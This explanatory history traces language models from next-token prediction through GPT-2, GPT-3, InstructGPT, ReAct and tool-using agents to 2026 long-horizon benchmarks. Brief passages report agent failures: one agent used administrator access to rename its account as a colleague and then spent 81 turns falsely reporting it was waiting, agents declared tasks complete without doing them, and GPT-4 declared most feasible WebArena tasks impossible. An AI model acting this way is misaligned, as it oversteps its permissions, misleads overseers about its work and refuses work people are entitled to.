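# How language models grew from continuing text to carrying out long tasks

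## How language models produce text and what makes a task long

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and so do the coding agents that, by late 2026, can finish some software projects that would take a person weeks. Both use the same basic operation, in which the model takes in some text and produces the next small piece of it.

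### Predicting the next token

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model represents each token as a whole number that points to one entry in its vocabulary (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*).

Suppose the text so far is "She poured the tea into a". The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary: perhaps 55% for "cup", 20% for "mug", and a sliver for each of the tens of thousands of others. Software then draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and feeds the longer text back to the model, which computes a fresh set of probabilities for whatever follows "cup". An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 such rounds. In symbols, the probability of a whole continuation x₁ … xₙ after an opening text c is the product of the separate predictions:

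P(x₁ … xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Each token the model generates becomes part of the text on which all later predictions depend, so a wrong word near the start can lead to errors in the rest of an answer.

A model can take into account only a limited amount of text at one time, called the context window. Bolin defines it as the maximum number of tokens in one call to the model, counting both input and output. Text outside the window has no effect on the prediction. Using a model does not normally change its parameters, so the model carries nothing over from one call to the next. For a fact from an hour ago to affect the prediction now, software has to put it back into the text.

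Models learn to predict during training, which has two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, developers start with a network whose parameters are set to random values. These parameters are adjustable numbers, often many billions of them. The developers run passages from a very large collection of text through the network and adjust the parameters slightly so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.7 if the model gave the right token a 50% probability and about 4.6 if it gave it 1%. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is the token that comes next in it. Learning grammar, facts and the conventions of program code helps lower the penalty, so the network learns a good deal of each.

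A model that has only been pretrained continues text, which is different from doing what a person asks. Given "Write a function that sorts a list", it may well produce a second exercise, as a textbook page would. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to change this. They train the model on examples of good answers, on people's judgements of which answer is better, and on the results of tasks the model attempts (reinforcement learning, which became central from 2024). The model still produces one token at a time, but post-training changes which tokens are likely. Developers of frontier models still use both stages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, from September 2026, credits that model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment.

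### From model to agent

A model alone only produces text. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act, see the result and act again. The software around the model, called a scaffold or, by many engineers, a "harness", supplies the tools, runs the loop and manages what goes into the context window. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness.

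*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents, describes a system in which the model only proposes actions. The harness, which is the software around the model, carries them out in a workspace made up of the files, applications and records that the work concerns. A test of an agent therefore measures the model and harness together. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, explains how it accounts for this on its measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its staff choose a scaffold, or harness, for each new model and adjust it before the real test begins, so that faults in the software are not mistaken for faults in the model.

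An invented example of a small repair job shows how the loop that Bolin describes works. A programmer maintains a billing program. One of its functions returns the number of days in a month, and an automatic test of that function fails. She types, "The test for February 2028 fails. Find the cause and fix it."

Before the model receives this sentence, the scaffold places it at the end of a much longer text. That text lists the available tools, including one that runs commands on the programmer's computer. It also contains general instructions, a note on which folders the agent may change and when it must ask permission, and the name of the current folder. The model reads all of this and writes a few lines of reasoning, followed by a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that the scaffold can recognise. Here the model requests a test run. The scaffold runs the tests and appends the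 output to the text, showing that one test failed because it expected 29 and got 28.

On the second call, the model reads everything from the first call plus the test output, and writes a request to display the file that contains the function. The scaffold appends the file. On the third call, the text includes the faulty line, which returns 28 for every February. The model writes a command that changes the rule so that February has 29 days in years divisible by four, and runs the tests again. The test for February 2028 now passes, but one for February 2100, which passed before, fails because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. With that result in the text, the model writes a corrected rule on the fourth call, and all the tests pass. On the fifth call, it writes no tool call, only a message telling the programmer that the function ignored leap years and now follows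 the full calendar rule.

The loop ends when the model responds without a tool call. Control then returns to the programmer whether or not the repair is sound, so a confident closing message is weak evidence of success. She wanted the changed file, which has to be checked separately. Xu and colleagues note that the software benchmark SWE-bench, for example, runs tests on the code as the agent left it.

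The example also shows why a long run can fill the context window. Each call repeats the whole history. If every round adds 1,000 tokens, the hundredth call takes in 100,000 tokens, and the hundred calls together take in about five million. Codex avoids much of the repeated computation by reusing earlier results for the part of the text that has not changed. Bolin writes that this makes the computation needed to run the model grow in proportion to the length of the conversation rather than with its square. The reused text still takes up space in the context window, however, and an agent can make hundreds of tool calls for a single request. Once the history passes a set size, Codex replaces it with a shorter version.

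### What "long" can mean

The length of a task can mean the number of steps an agent takes, the number of tokens it reads and writes, the clock time of the run, or human time, which is how long a skilled person would need for the same task. The leap-year repair is short by all four measures: it takes five calls to the model, a few thousand tokens, a minute or two of clock time, and perhaps ten minutes for a programmer who had never opened the file.

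In other runs the measures give very different results. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. A person would need a few minutes, plus however long Turner took to reply. The agent, logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for an answer. The run lasted 98 actions and 22 minutes, and the agent never copied the repository. The task was long by step count, but most of the steps came from the agent's mistake, and only two of the actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent.

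An agent may take many steps because the task is demanding or because it keeps making mistakes, and the step count alone isn't enough to tell which. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguish the number of steps a task requires from the number an agent takes in a particular run. Repeated failures can stretch a task that requires twenty operations to eighty.

Token counts are no better as a guide to difficulty. Runs of Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent manages a simulated vending business, exceed 20 million tokens, although the individual decisions are simple. Clock time depends on the model, the hardware and the limits that testers set. From simulations of a computer-use test, OpenAI estimated that GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, took roughly 75 minutes on the same tasks.

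Human time is a useful measure of a task's length because it doesn't change with the model attempting the task, though it does depend on the person. METR assumes a skilled person with little or no background in the particular project, such as a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who has worked on the code for years might need far less time. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, uses human time to describe how demanding tasks are, but readers often mistake it for the length of time an AI system can work unattended. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write code in one go and look up fewer things. An agent might therefore finish eight hours of human work in an hour or two.

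Adding up human hours can also mislead when the parts of the work don't depend on one another. METR, for example, counts a set of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A thousand people, or a thousand copies of a model, could finish the set in an hour by working in parallel, and a mistake on one problem wouldn't affect the others. Searching ten million words for a few scattered facts is the same kind of job, because several workers can each search part of the text.

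METR contrasts this with debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. The failure for February 2100 was a small example of this. Wang and colleagues reach a similar view from the study of reliable computer systems. They call a task long-horizon when its outcome depends materially on keeping track of state, maintaining dependencies or recovering from problems over repeated interactions.

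Most large projects lie somewhere between the two. Several people can write the parts of a compiler (a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run) at the same time, but someone has to make sure the parts work together. This coordination matters more for the time-horizon measure as projects get longer. METR (2026) pointed out in January that its test tasks are self-contained, whereas most months-long tasks that people do require collaboration. It is therefore unclear whether a system with a three-year time horizon could replace a person on a three-year project on its own, or would need the kind of feedback a manager gives.

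### Where things stand in December 2026

Agents do best on work with a precise goal and a reliable way to check the result. By March 2026 they had written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take people many weeks or months. The results had flaws, but Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, judged them better than a naive reading of the agents' measured time horizons would have suggested. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

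Performance remains uneven even within one company's technical work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the running of trained models. Models also do less well on tasks that call for judgement. METR's November update included some of these, and models did worse than people at one of them, scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own daily work, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none met the standard it expects of an employee.

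Observers disagree about how to interpret the measurements. In METR's latest assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the capabilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal use of AI to argue that extrapolations from METR's chart overstate, by a factor of thirty or more, the length of task that agents at those companies complete reliably.

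Cotra is considering large projects with unusually exact specifications, while Naam is considering ordinary research inside a company. METR describes its tasks as much cleaner than most paid labour and reports that agents do worse on messier ones, so both sides accept that real work is harder for agents than the tests are. They disagree about how large the gap is and how it is changing. Naam believes it is widening every month.

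## From continuing text to following instructions, 2018 to 2022

In 2018 a language model was mostly a starting point for building other systems. OpenAI pretrained its first GPT model, with roughly 117 million parameters, on ordinary text. To make it do a particular task, developers then had to fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of that task. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that fine-tuning usually required thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each new task. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers found that one model could do many tasks if they changed only the text they gave it. They then found that a fairly small amount of extra training on human judgements made models respond to plain requests.

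### Tasks phrased as text to continue

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from the text of about eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next word, according to the company's *Better language models and their implications* (2019).

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the accompanying paper by Radford, Wu and colleagues, gives reasons to expect more from GPT-2 than continuing text. A system built for one task estimates P(output | input), while a general system has to estimate P(output | input, task). Words can describe the task as well as the input, so a good enough model of text could in principle estimate this too. The web also contains many examples of people doing tasks in passing. One page in the training data quoted a man who disliked the word "perfume"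 and thought the French "parfum" somewhat better, and a model that predicts "parfum" there has done a little translation.

To test this, the researchers wrote each task as an unfinished text and left the model's parameters unchanged. For a summary, they put "TL;DR:" after a news article, because people online often write that abbreviation ("too long; didn't read") before a summary. For translation, they listed a few pairs in the form "english sentence = french sentence" and ended with a new English sentence and an equals sign. For questions about a document, they supplied the document and the conversation so far, followed by "A:".

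The results were uneven. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, GPT-2 scored 55 on a 100-point measure of overlap with the reference answers, while people score about 89. GPT-2 matched or beat three of four baseline systems that had trained on more than 127,000 question-answer pairs, though Radford and colleagues noticed that it often answered "who" questions with any name from the document. Its summaries scored 21.4 on a standard measure, compared with 21.0 for three sentences picked at random from the article. Removing the "TL;DR:" cue lowered the score to 15.0, so the cue did affect what the model wrote. Its translations into French were worse than word-for-word substitution from a bilingual word list. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, it got 4.1% right. Radford and colleagues called GPT-2's performance "far from use-able" in practice.

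### Examples in the prompt

GPT-3, which followed in 2020, used nearly the same design with 175 billion parameters and a training run of 300 billion tokens. Its context window held 2,048 tokens, enough for somewhere between 10 and 100 worked examples of a typical task. Brown and colleagues made this their main method, called few-shot prompting. For addition, a prompt with a single worked example takes this form:

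```
Q: What is 48 plus 76? A: 124
Q: What is 31 plus 25? A:
```

The model continues the text after the last "A:", likely with a number that fits the pattern. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with no examples, one example, and as many as the researchers chose.

| Task | None | One | Many |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |
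| Two-digit multiplication | 19.8 | 27.4 | 29.2 |
| Removing symbols inserted between a word's letters | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The TriviaQA score was higher than those of the best fine-tuned systems of the time, including one that could look up documents. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 also correctly answered every two-digit addition problem and 80.2% of three-digit ones, but only about 25% of four-digit ones and below 10% of five-digit ones.

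GPT-3 failed completely at recovering words spelled backwards, and one likely reason is that it reads tokens, which usually cover several letters. It also did badly at comparing two sentences. When asked whether a word had the same meaning in both, it was right 49.4% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. On ANLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, all the smaller versions performed at chance and the full model did only somewhat better. Brown and colleagues suggested that a model that predicts text from left to right is poorly suited to such tasks because they require looking back and forth between passages. In longer texts, GPT-3 also repeated itself, contradicted itself and lost coherence.

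Even the model's makers were unsure whether it learned anything from the examples. It might have worked out a new task on the spot or recognised one from its training. It must mostly have recognised translation, but removing stray punctuation from words looks more like a task it worked out on the spot, since the task is artificial and the model could hardly do it without examples.

### Judging programs by running them

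Most of these tests compared the model's words with reference words. That works badly for computer programs, because programs that look different can do the same thing, and a single wrong character can make a program fail. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) instead tested the model's programs by running them. They had fine-tuned GPT models of up to 12 billion parameters on 159 gigabytes of public Python code, and called the result Codex.

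Their test, HumanEval, has 164 problems, which the researchers wrote by hand because the training data already contained solutions to many published exercises. Each problem gives the model the first line of a function and a description of what the function should do. One problem is to add up the odd numbers in even positions of a list. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1 the answer is 12, because programmers count positions from zero, which puts 5 and 7 in even positions. The model writes the rest of the function, and software runs it in a sealed-off environment against unit tests, which are small automatic checks of the output for given inputs. Each problem has 7.7 tests on average, and the function must pass all of them.

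A model can also make several attempts at each problem. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues generated n = 200 attempts per problem, counted the number c that passed, and averaged this quantity over the problems:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the chance that all k chosen attempts failed. If 20 of 200 attempts pass, pass@1 is 10% and pass@10 is about 66%.

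Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each, and GPT-3 solved none. With 100 attempts per problem, Codex wrote at least one working program for 70.2%. A version trained further on correct standalone functions reached 37.7% with one attempt and 77.5% with 100. The researchers also tried a more realistic case, in which no tests are available to choose among the 100 programs. Choosing the program to which this version had assigned the highest average probability per token solved 44.5% of the problems. For another 33%, the model had written a working program but its probabilities did not pick it out. Developers later used outside checks like these tests for training as well as evaluation, by rewarding models for passing them.

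Codex succeeded less often when the description chained many operations, even simple ones, and this weakness matters for longer work.

### Training on human preferences

None of these models reliably did what a user asked unless the user wrote the prompt so that the desired answer was its natural continuation. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, attributed this to the training objective, since predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They trained InstructGPT from GPT-3 in three steps, using judgements from about 40 contractors.

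In the first step, contractors wrote good responses to a range of requests, some they wrote themselves and some from OpenAI's customers. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations, which covered about 13,000 prompts. This used the same next-token training as before, on text that shows an assistant answering requests.

Next came comparisons. For some 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. Ranking is quicker than writing, and nine ranked responses yield 36 pairs. The researchers used the pairs to train a second network, the reward model, which takes in a prompt and a response and gives out a single number r. They interpreted the numbers as follows:

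P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two responses receive equal numbers, each has an even chance of being preferred, and a response that leads by 2 has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the reward model so that it gives high probabilities to the choices the contractors made. For contractors whose rankings were not in its training data, it predicted the preferred response about 70% of the time. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

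In the last step, reinforcement learning, people no longer rated each answer. The language model wrote a response to one of about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model is only an approximation of human taste, and a language model that chases its score too hard will find responses that score well and read badly. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty that grew as the model's probabilities moved away from those of the model trained on demonstrations:

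reward = r(x, y) − β log [P_new(y | x) / P_demo(y | x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The training also included some ordinary pretraining, because without it the model got worse at several standard language tests. Each round ended after one response, so the training did not reward a model for completing tasks that take many steps.

The contractors preferred the responses of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the models were the same size, the contractors chose InstructGPT over GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 had a carefully written few-shot prompt. On tasks that called for using only the information supplied, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

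The small model had learned to attempt the task it was given, but this does not mean it had more knowledge. Most of the prompts were typical customer requests, such as drafting and brainstorming, where an answer that ignores the request is worthless however much knowledge the model has stored. Ouyang and colleagues found that the small model still accepted false premises in questions and hedged at length when answering simple ones. OpenAI used much the same method to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

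### Writing out the steps

A model can also fail because it answers without first working through the steps. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) includes a question about how many apples a cafeteria has left if it starts with 23, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more. When the prompt contained a solved example that gave only the question and answer, the model answered 27. When the researchers added the arithmetic to that example before its answer, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

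Putting eight worked examples in the prompt, without retraining, improved large models' results on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics word problems. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, went from 17.9% correct to 56.9%, GPT-3 from 15.6% to 46.9%, and Codex from 19.7% to 63.1%. Small models gained nothing and often did worse, because they tended to write fluent steps that made no sense. A version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters fell from 4.0% to 2.4%. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, notes that large models didn't need the worked examples, since they also wrote out steps when the prompt included the words "Let's think step by step".

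The steps help partly because the network produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers. If the first token after the question has to be the answer, the model must solve the whole problem in that pass, however hard it is. Thirty tokens of working give it thirty more passes. They also let it store intermediate results. Once it has written "3", it can use that number to predict the next token.

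Wei and colleagues tested whether the extra passes or the content of the steps mattered. In one variant the model wrote a row of dots before its answer, which supplied extra passes but no content. Google's LaMDA model scored 6.4% on GSM8K that way, compared with 6.5% with no working and 14.3% with full steps. Putting the steps after the answer didn't help either (6.1%). So extra computation helped these models little unless the text carried information forward. Nobody had trained them to use dots, however, so the experiment leaves open whether a model could learn to.

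The same paper includes an early measurement of how performance changes with the number of steps. The task was to join the last letters of the words in a name, and the examples in the prompt all had two words. When prompted to write out its steps, PaLM solved almost all two-word names, 94.8% of three-word names and 63.0% of four-word names. Without the steps, it solved almost none of the three- and four-word names. Later models learned through reinforcement learning to write such steps without a special prompt. HumanEval and GSM8K have long been too easy to distinguish the best of these models.

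### Imitation or ability

Researchers disagreed at the time about how to interpret these abilities. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues argued that a language model strings together words and phrases from its training data according to how they tend to combine, without reference to meaning. On this view, readers supply the meaning, taking fluent text as evidence of a mind behind it. Others took the term "few-shot learner" more or less literally. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a researchers' workshop about GPT-3, records that participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more data. Several expected still larger models to become better at learning new skills from a few examples.

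Both camps could cite things the models had done. GPT-2 wrote about fires burning under water. When asked to correct the grammar of a sentence about renting a house cheap, GPT-3 dropped the word "cheap" and lost part of the meaning. Yet when Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 of their three-digit addition problems, they found only 17. The wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one, a mistake that a model looking up memorised sums would not make. Codex is even harder to explain as copying, because its test problems were new and its programs had to run.

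Later evidence has gone against the view that these systems can only recombine what they have read. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes studies that found structured computation inside trained networks, including internal representations of the state of an arithmetic problem and circuits that process symbols in three stages. Learning to predict text can evidently produce mechanisms for working out answers. The agents that wrote a C compiler by early 2026 are also hard to explain as mere imitation, though by then developers also trained models on whether their work succeeded, so these were no longer the purely text-trained systems that Bender and her colleagues had in view. The evidence does not settle their claim about meaning. A program that passes its tests is evidence of competence, but a philosopher can accept that and still deny that the model understands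 anything. Wei and colleagues likewise declined to say whether a network that writes out correct steps is "reasoning".

### Did abilities appear suddenly?

The other dispute was about whether new abilities could be predicted. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They argued that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the results of smaller models. For example, the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 solved two-digit addition and subtraction problems about half the time and every other kind of arithmetic problem less than 10% of the time. The full model, the next size up, solved most three-digit problems.

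Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps came largely from the scoring. Suppose an answer has four tokens, a model gets each one right with probability p, and the test gives credit only if all four are right. The score is then p⁴. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 6% to 24% to 66%. When they rescored arithmetic answers by how far each was from the correct one, models in the GPT-3 family improved gradually with size.

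The spacing of the models also exaggerates the effect. No model falls in the thirteenfold gap between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so even a fairly gentle rise would look like a step. Codex's pass rates, by contrast, climbed smoothly with size, although HumanEval gives no partial credit. The 2025 survey nevertheless reviews benchmark results that improved abruptly on particular tasks as models grew, and it describes such improvements as hard to predict from smaller models.

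A jump that comes from strict scoring can still matter in practice. Someone who needs a correct sum or a working program gets little from one that is nearly right, so users may experience a steady underlying improvement as a sudden one. The choice of measure is therefore important for forecasting. The error in predicting text fell along a regular curve as OpenAI used more computation for training, but that curve did not show when models would manage three-digit addition. METR later tried to find a measure that rises steadily and also describes something people want done. Its measure, the time horizon, puts GPT-2 and GPT-3 at seconds of human work.

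## The first tool-using agents, 2021 to 2024

GPT-3 could only write text, so it couldn't look up a fact even though it could explain how to. Researchers got around this by having software carry out commands that the model wrote.

### Training a model to use tools

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. At each step, the model read a summary containing the question, part of the current web page and a few other details. It then wrote one command, such as to run a search, follow a link, scroll, quote a passage or stop. The software carried out the command and wrote a new summary, which was the model's only record of its earlier steps. After at most 100 actions, the model wrote its answer from the question and the passages it had quoted.

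A pretrained model can't operate WebGPT's browser because it doesn't know the format of the commands. The researchers therefore recorded about 6,000 sessions of people answering questions with the same browser and trained the model to imitate them. They also collected about 21,500 human comparisons between pairs of answers and used most of them to train a reward model. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Judges preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' 56% of the time and to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time.

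The researchers also tried reinforcement learning. The reward model gave a score only at the end of each browsing session, so the training rewarded a chain of actions, unlike InstructGPT's. Reinforcement learning helped less than picking the best of 64 answers. Judges preferred the resulting model to the one trained only on demonstrations 58% of the time, compared with 68% for best-of-64.

Recording people at work is expensive. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, found a way to make training examples from ordinary web text. They prompted GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to insert possible calls to a calculator, a calendar, a search engine, a translator and a question-answering system. Software ran every call, and the researchers kept a call only if its result made the next few tokens easier to predict:

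L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

Here L⁺ is the prediction penalty when the model has seen the call and its result. L⁻ is the lower of the penalties with no call and with the call but not its result. The threshold τ is the minimum reduction in the penalty needed to keep a call. In a sentence about the length of the Nile, the question-answering system returned "6,853 km", which lowered the penalty by 2.08. In a sentence about "85 patients (23%)", the calculator divided 85 by 23. The result didn't help predict the text that followed, so the filter removed the call.

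Schick and colleagues then trained GPT-J on the text with the surviving calls in it. On three sets of arithmetic word problems, the trained model scored 40.4%, 29.4% and 44.0%, while GPT-3, about 25 times larger, scored 14.0%, 10.0% and 19.8%. On the general-knowledge questions of TriviaQA, it scored 48.8%, below GPT-3's 65.9%. The researchers attributed this partly to the simplicity of the search engine and partly to the model's inability to rephrase a failed search. Because they had generated each call separately, the training text had no examples of one tool's output being used as another's input. They also allowed only one call per question, so that the model wouldn't get stuck calling tools without answering.

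### Alternating thoughts and actions

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) got a model to carry out multi-step tasks without further training. In their main experiments, they gave PaLM, the Google model from the chain-of-thought experiments, a few worked examples in which a person had written down both actions and reasoning. PaLM then worked through a new task in the same format.

At step t, the model reads the context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), where each o is an observation and each a is an action. An ordinary agent chooses its next action from A, the set of actions the environment accepts. ReAct enlarges this set to A ∪ L, where L contains every possible piece of language. ReAct calls an item from L a thought. A thought changes nothing outside the text, but it affects the model's later predictions.

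```
context = worked examples + task + first observation
repeat:
    output = the model's continuation of context
    append output to context
    if output is an action:
        run it in the environment
        append the observation to context
until the task ends or the step limit is reached
```

ALFWorld, one of the tests, is a text game set in a simulated house. In one game the agent had to put a clean knife on a countertop. This is a shortened and reworded version of its run, which leaves out the ten places it looked first:

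| Output of the model | Kind | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| Find a knife, wash it at the sink, then put it on a countertop | Thought | |
| Go to countertop 2 | Action | A cup, a knife, a plate, a potato |
| Take the knife | Action | Knife picked up |
| I have the knife, so the sink is next | Thought | |
| Go to the sink | Action | A fork, a lettuce, a spatula |
| Clean the knife | Action | Knife cleaned |
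| Now it has to go on a countertop | Thought | |
| Go to countertop 1 and put the knife down | Two actions | Task complete |

The researchers ran the same game with the thoughts removed from the worked examples. The agent found the knife but tried to clean it before going to the sink, and the game returned a message that nothing happened. It then went round the three countertops, repeatedly trying to pick up knives and to clean the one it already had.

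The table shows the percentage of tasks completed in ALFWorld and WebShop. WebShop is a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products, where the agent must buy one that meets every requirement in an instruction.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct (one or two examples in the prompt) | 71 | 40.0 |
| The same examples without thoughts | 45 | 30.1 |
| Systems trained to imitate people or expert runs | 37 | 29.1 |
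| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | – | 28.7 |
| Expert people | – | 59.6 |

The ALFWorld figures are for the best of several runs with each method. ReAct averaged 57% over six prompts, and its worst result, 48%, was better than the best result from any other method. The imitation system for ALFWorld had trained on 100,000 expert runs for each type of task.

ReAct had a smaller advantage, or none, on problems that mostly required reasoning. On questions that require combining several Wikipedia articles, it answered 27.4% correctly, compared with 29.4% for chain-of-thought prompting without access to Wikipedia. Chain-of-thought answers failed mostly because the model invented facts. ReAct avoided that, but often failed because a search found nothing useful or because the model kept repeating its thoughts and actions.

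*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for the ALFWorld results. It attributes the success to worked examples that closely resemble the test task, and reports that small changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, hurt performance. Similarity alone can't explain the original results, because the version without thoughts used the same examples and did much worse. But the criticism is a good reason to doubt that ReAct prompting gave models a general ability to plan. Someone with a new kind of task may not have a closely matching example to give the model.

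### AutoGPT and the agents of 2023

In March 2023 the developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, an open-source program that let GPT-4 work toward a goal set by the user, such as researching a market. GPT-4 divided the goal into smaller tasks and worked through them with a web browser and a set of files. AutoGPT and similar programs, such as BabyAGI, quickly became popular, but they often failed to finish the projects they started.

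*Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2023) describes AutoGPT getting stuck in loops and failing to notice that it was stuck or had wandered off the task. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) tested other agents built on GPT-4 and ended a run if the agent kept repeating nearly identical commands, gave up, or declared the task complete, even if it had done nothing. These agents could break a task into sensible parts and often do the individual steps, such as operating Amazon's cloud services from a command line, but they had trouble sustaining progress through a whole run.

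Language models are trained to continue text, which helps explain the loops. After a command has failed twice in the same way, the text contains a pattern that the model may well continue. Yao and colleagues suspected that always choosing the most probable token made this worse. Post-training had also mostly rewarded single good responses, so models had little practice recovering from a failed step.

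Agents lost track of their tasks partly because their context windows were small. Even the larger version of GPT-4 held only 32,768 tokens, and a few web pages could take up much of that. When the window filled, the program had to drop or shorten older text, which might include the reason for a subtask or a record of what the agent had already tried. An agent comparing five suppliers could research the second one again because nothing in its context showed that it had already done so. Each extra step also gave the agent another chance to make a serious mistake.

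Agents stopped too early, or carried on pointlessly, because the same model set the subtasks, did them and judged the results. "Research complete" is a plausible continuation whether or not the research is complete. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) argues that a model grading its own work tends to be lenient, and that a judge that sees only the agent's text can't tell whether a claim in it is true. Self-assessment works better when the text includes outside evidence, such as the output of a program's tests, but market research offers little evidence of that kind.

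### Three tests that fixed the starting point

Three sets of tasks from 2023 put numbers on how far these systems were from being useful.

| Test | Task | Number of tasks | Best first score | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Change a program's code to resolve a reported issue | 2,294 | 1.96% (Claude 2) | Not measured |
| WebArena | Carry out a request on working copies of websites | 812 | 14.41% (GPT-4) | 78.24% |
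| GAIA | Find the single short answer to a question, using tools | 466 | 15% (GPT-4 with plugins) | 92% |

To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 changes that programmers had proposed to 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that resolved a reported issue and made at least one failing test pass, so a person had already solved every problem in the set. The model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and must write a change that passes the same tests without breaking other features. Passing doesn't guarantee that the project's maintainers would accept the code.

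The average project has 438,000 lines of code, and the human fix changes about 33 of them. The first models tested weren't agents and couldn't explore the code. A search program chose files to put in the prompt, and the model wrote its change in one go. When the prompt had room for 27,000 tokens of code, the search missed every relevant file in almost half of the cases. Even when the researchers supplied the right files, Claude 2 resolved just 4.8% of the issues.

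For *WebArena* (2023), Zhou, Xu and colleagues built an online shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a store-management system, and filled them with data from real sites. One task is to find the art museums in Pittsburgh, plan a short route between them and write the route into a project's description file. Software checks the answer or the final state of the site, so any method that produces the right result counts. Computer science students took 110 seconds per task on average.

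WebArena also measured how often a model gave up too early. A few of its tasks are impossible, and the instructions told the model to stop if it met one. GPT-4 declared 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible. Without that instruction, its overall success rate rose from 11.70% to 14.41%, but the share of impossible tasks it recognised fell from 78% to 44%.

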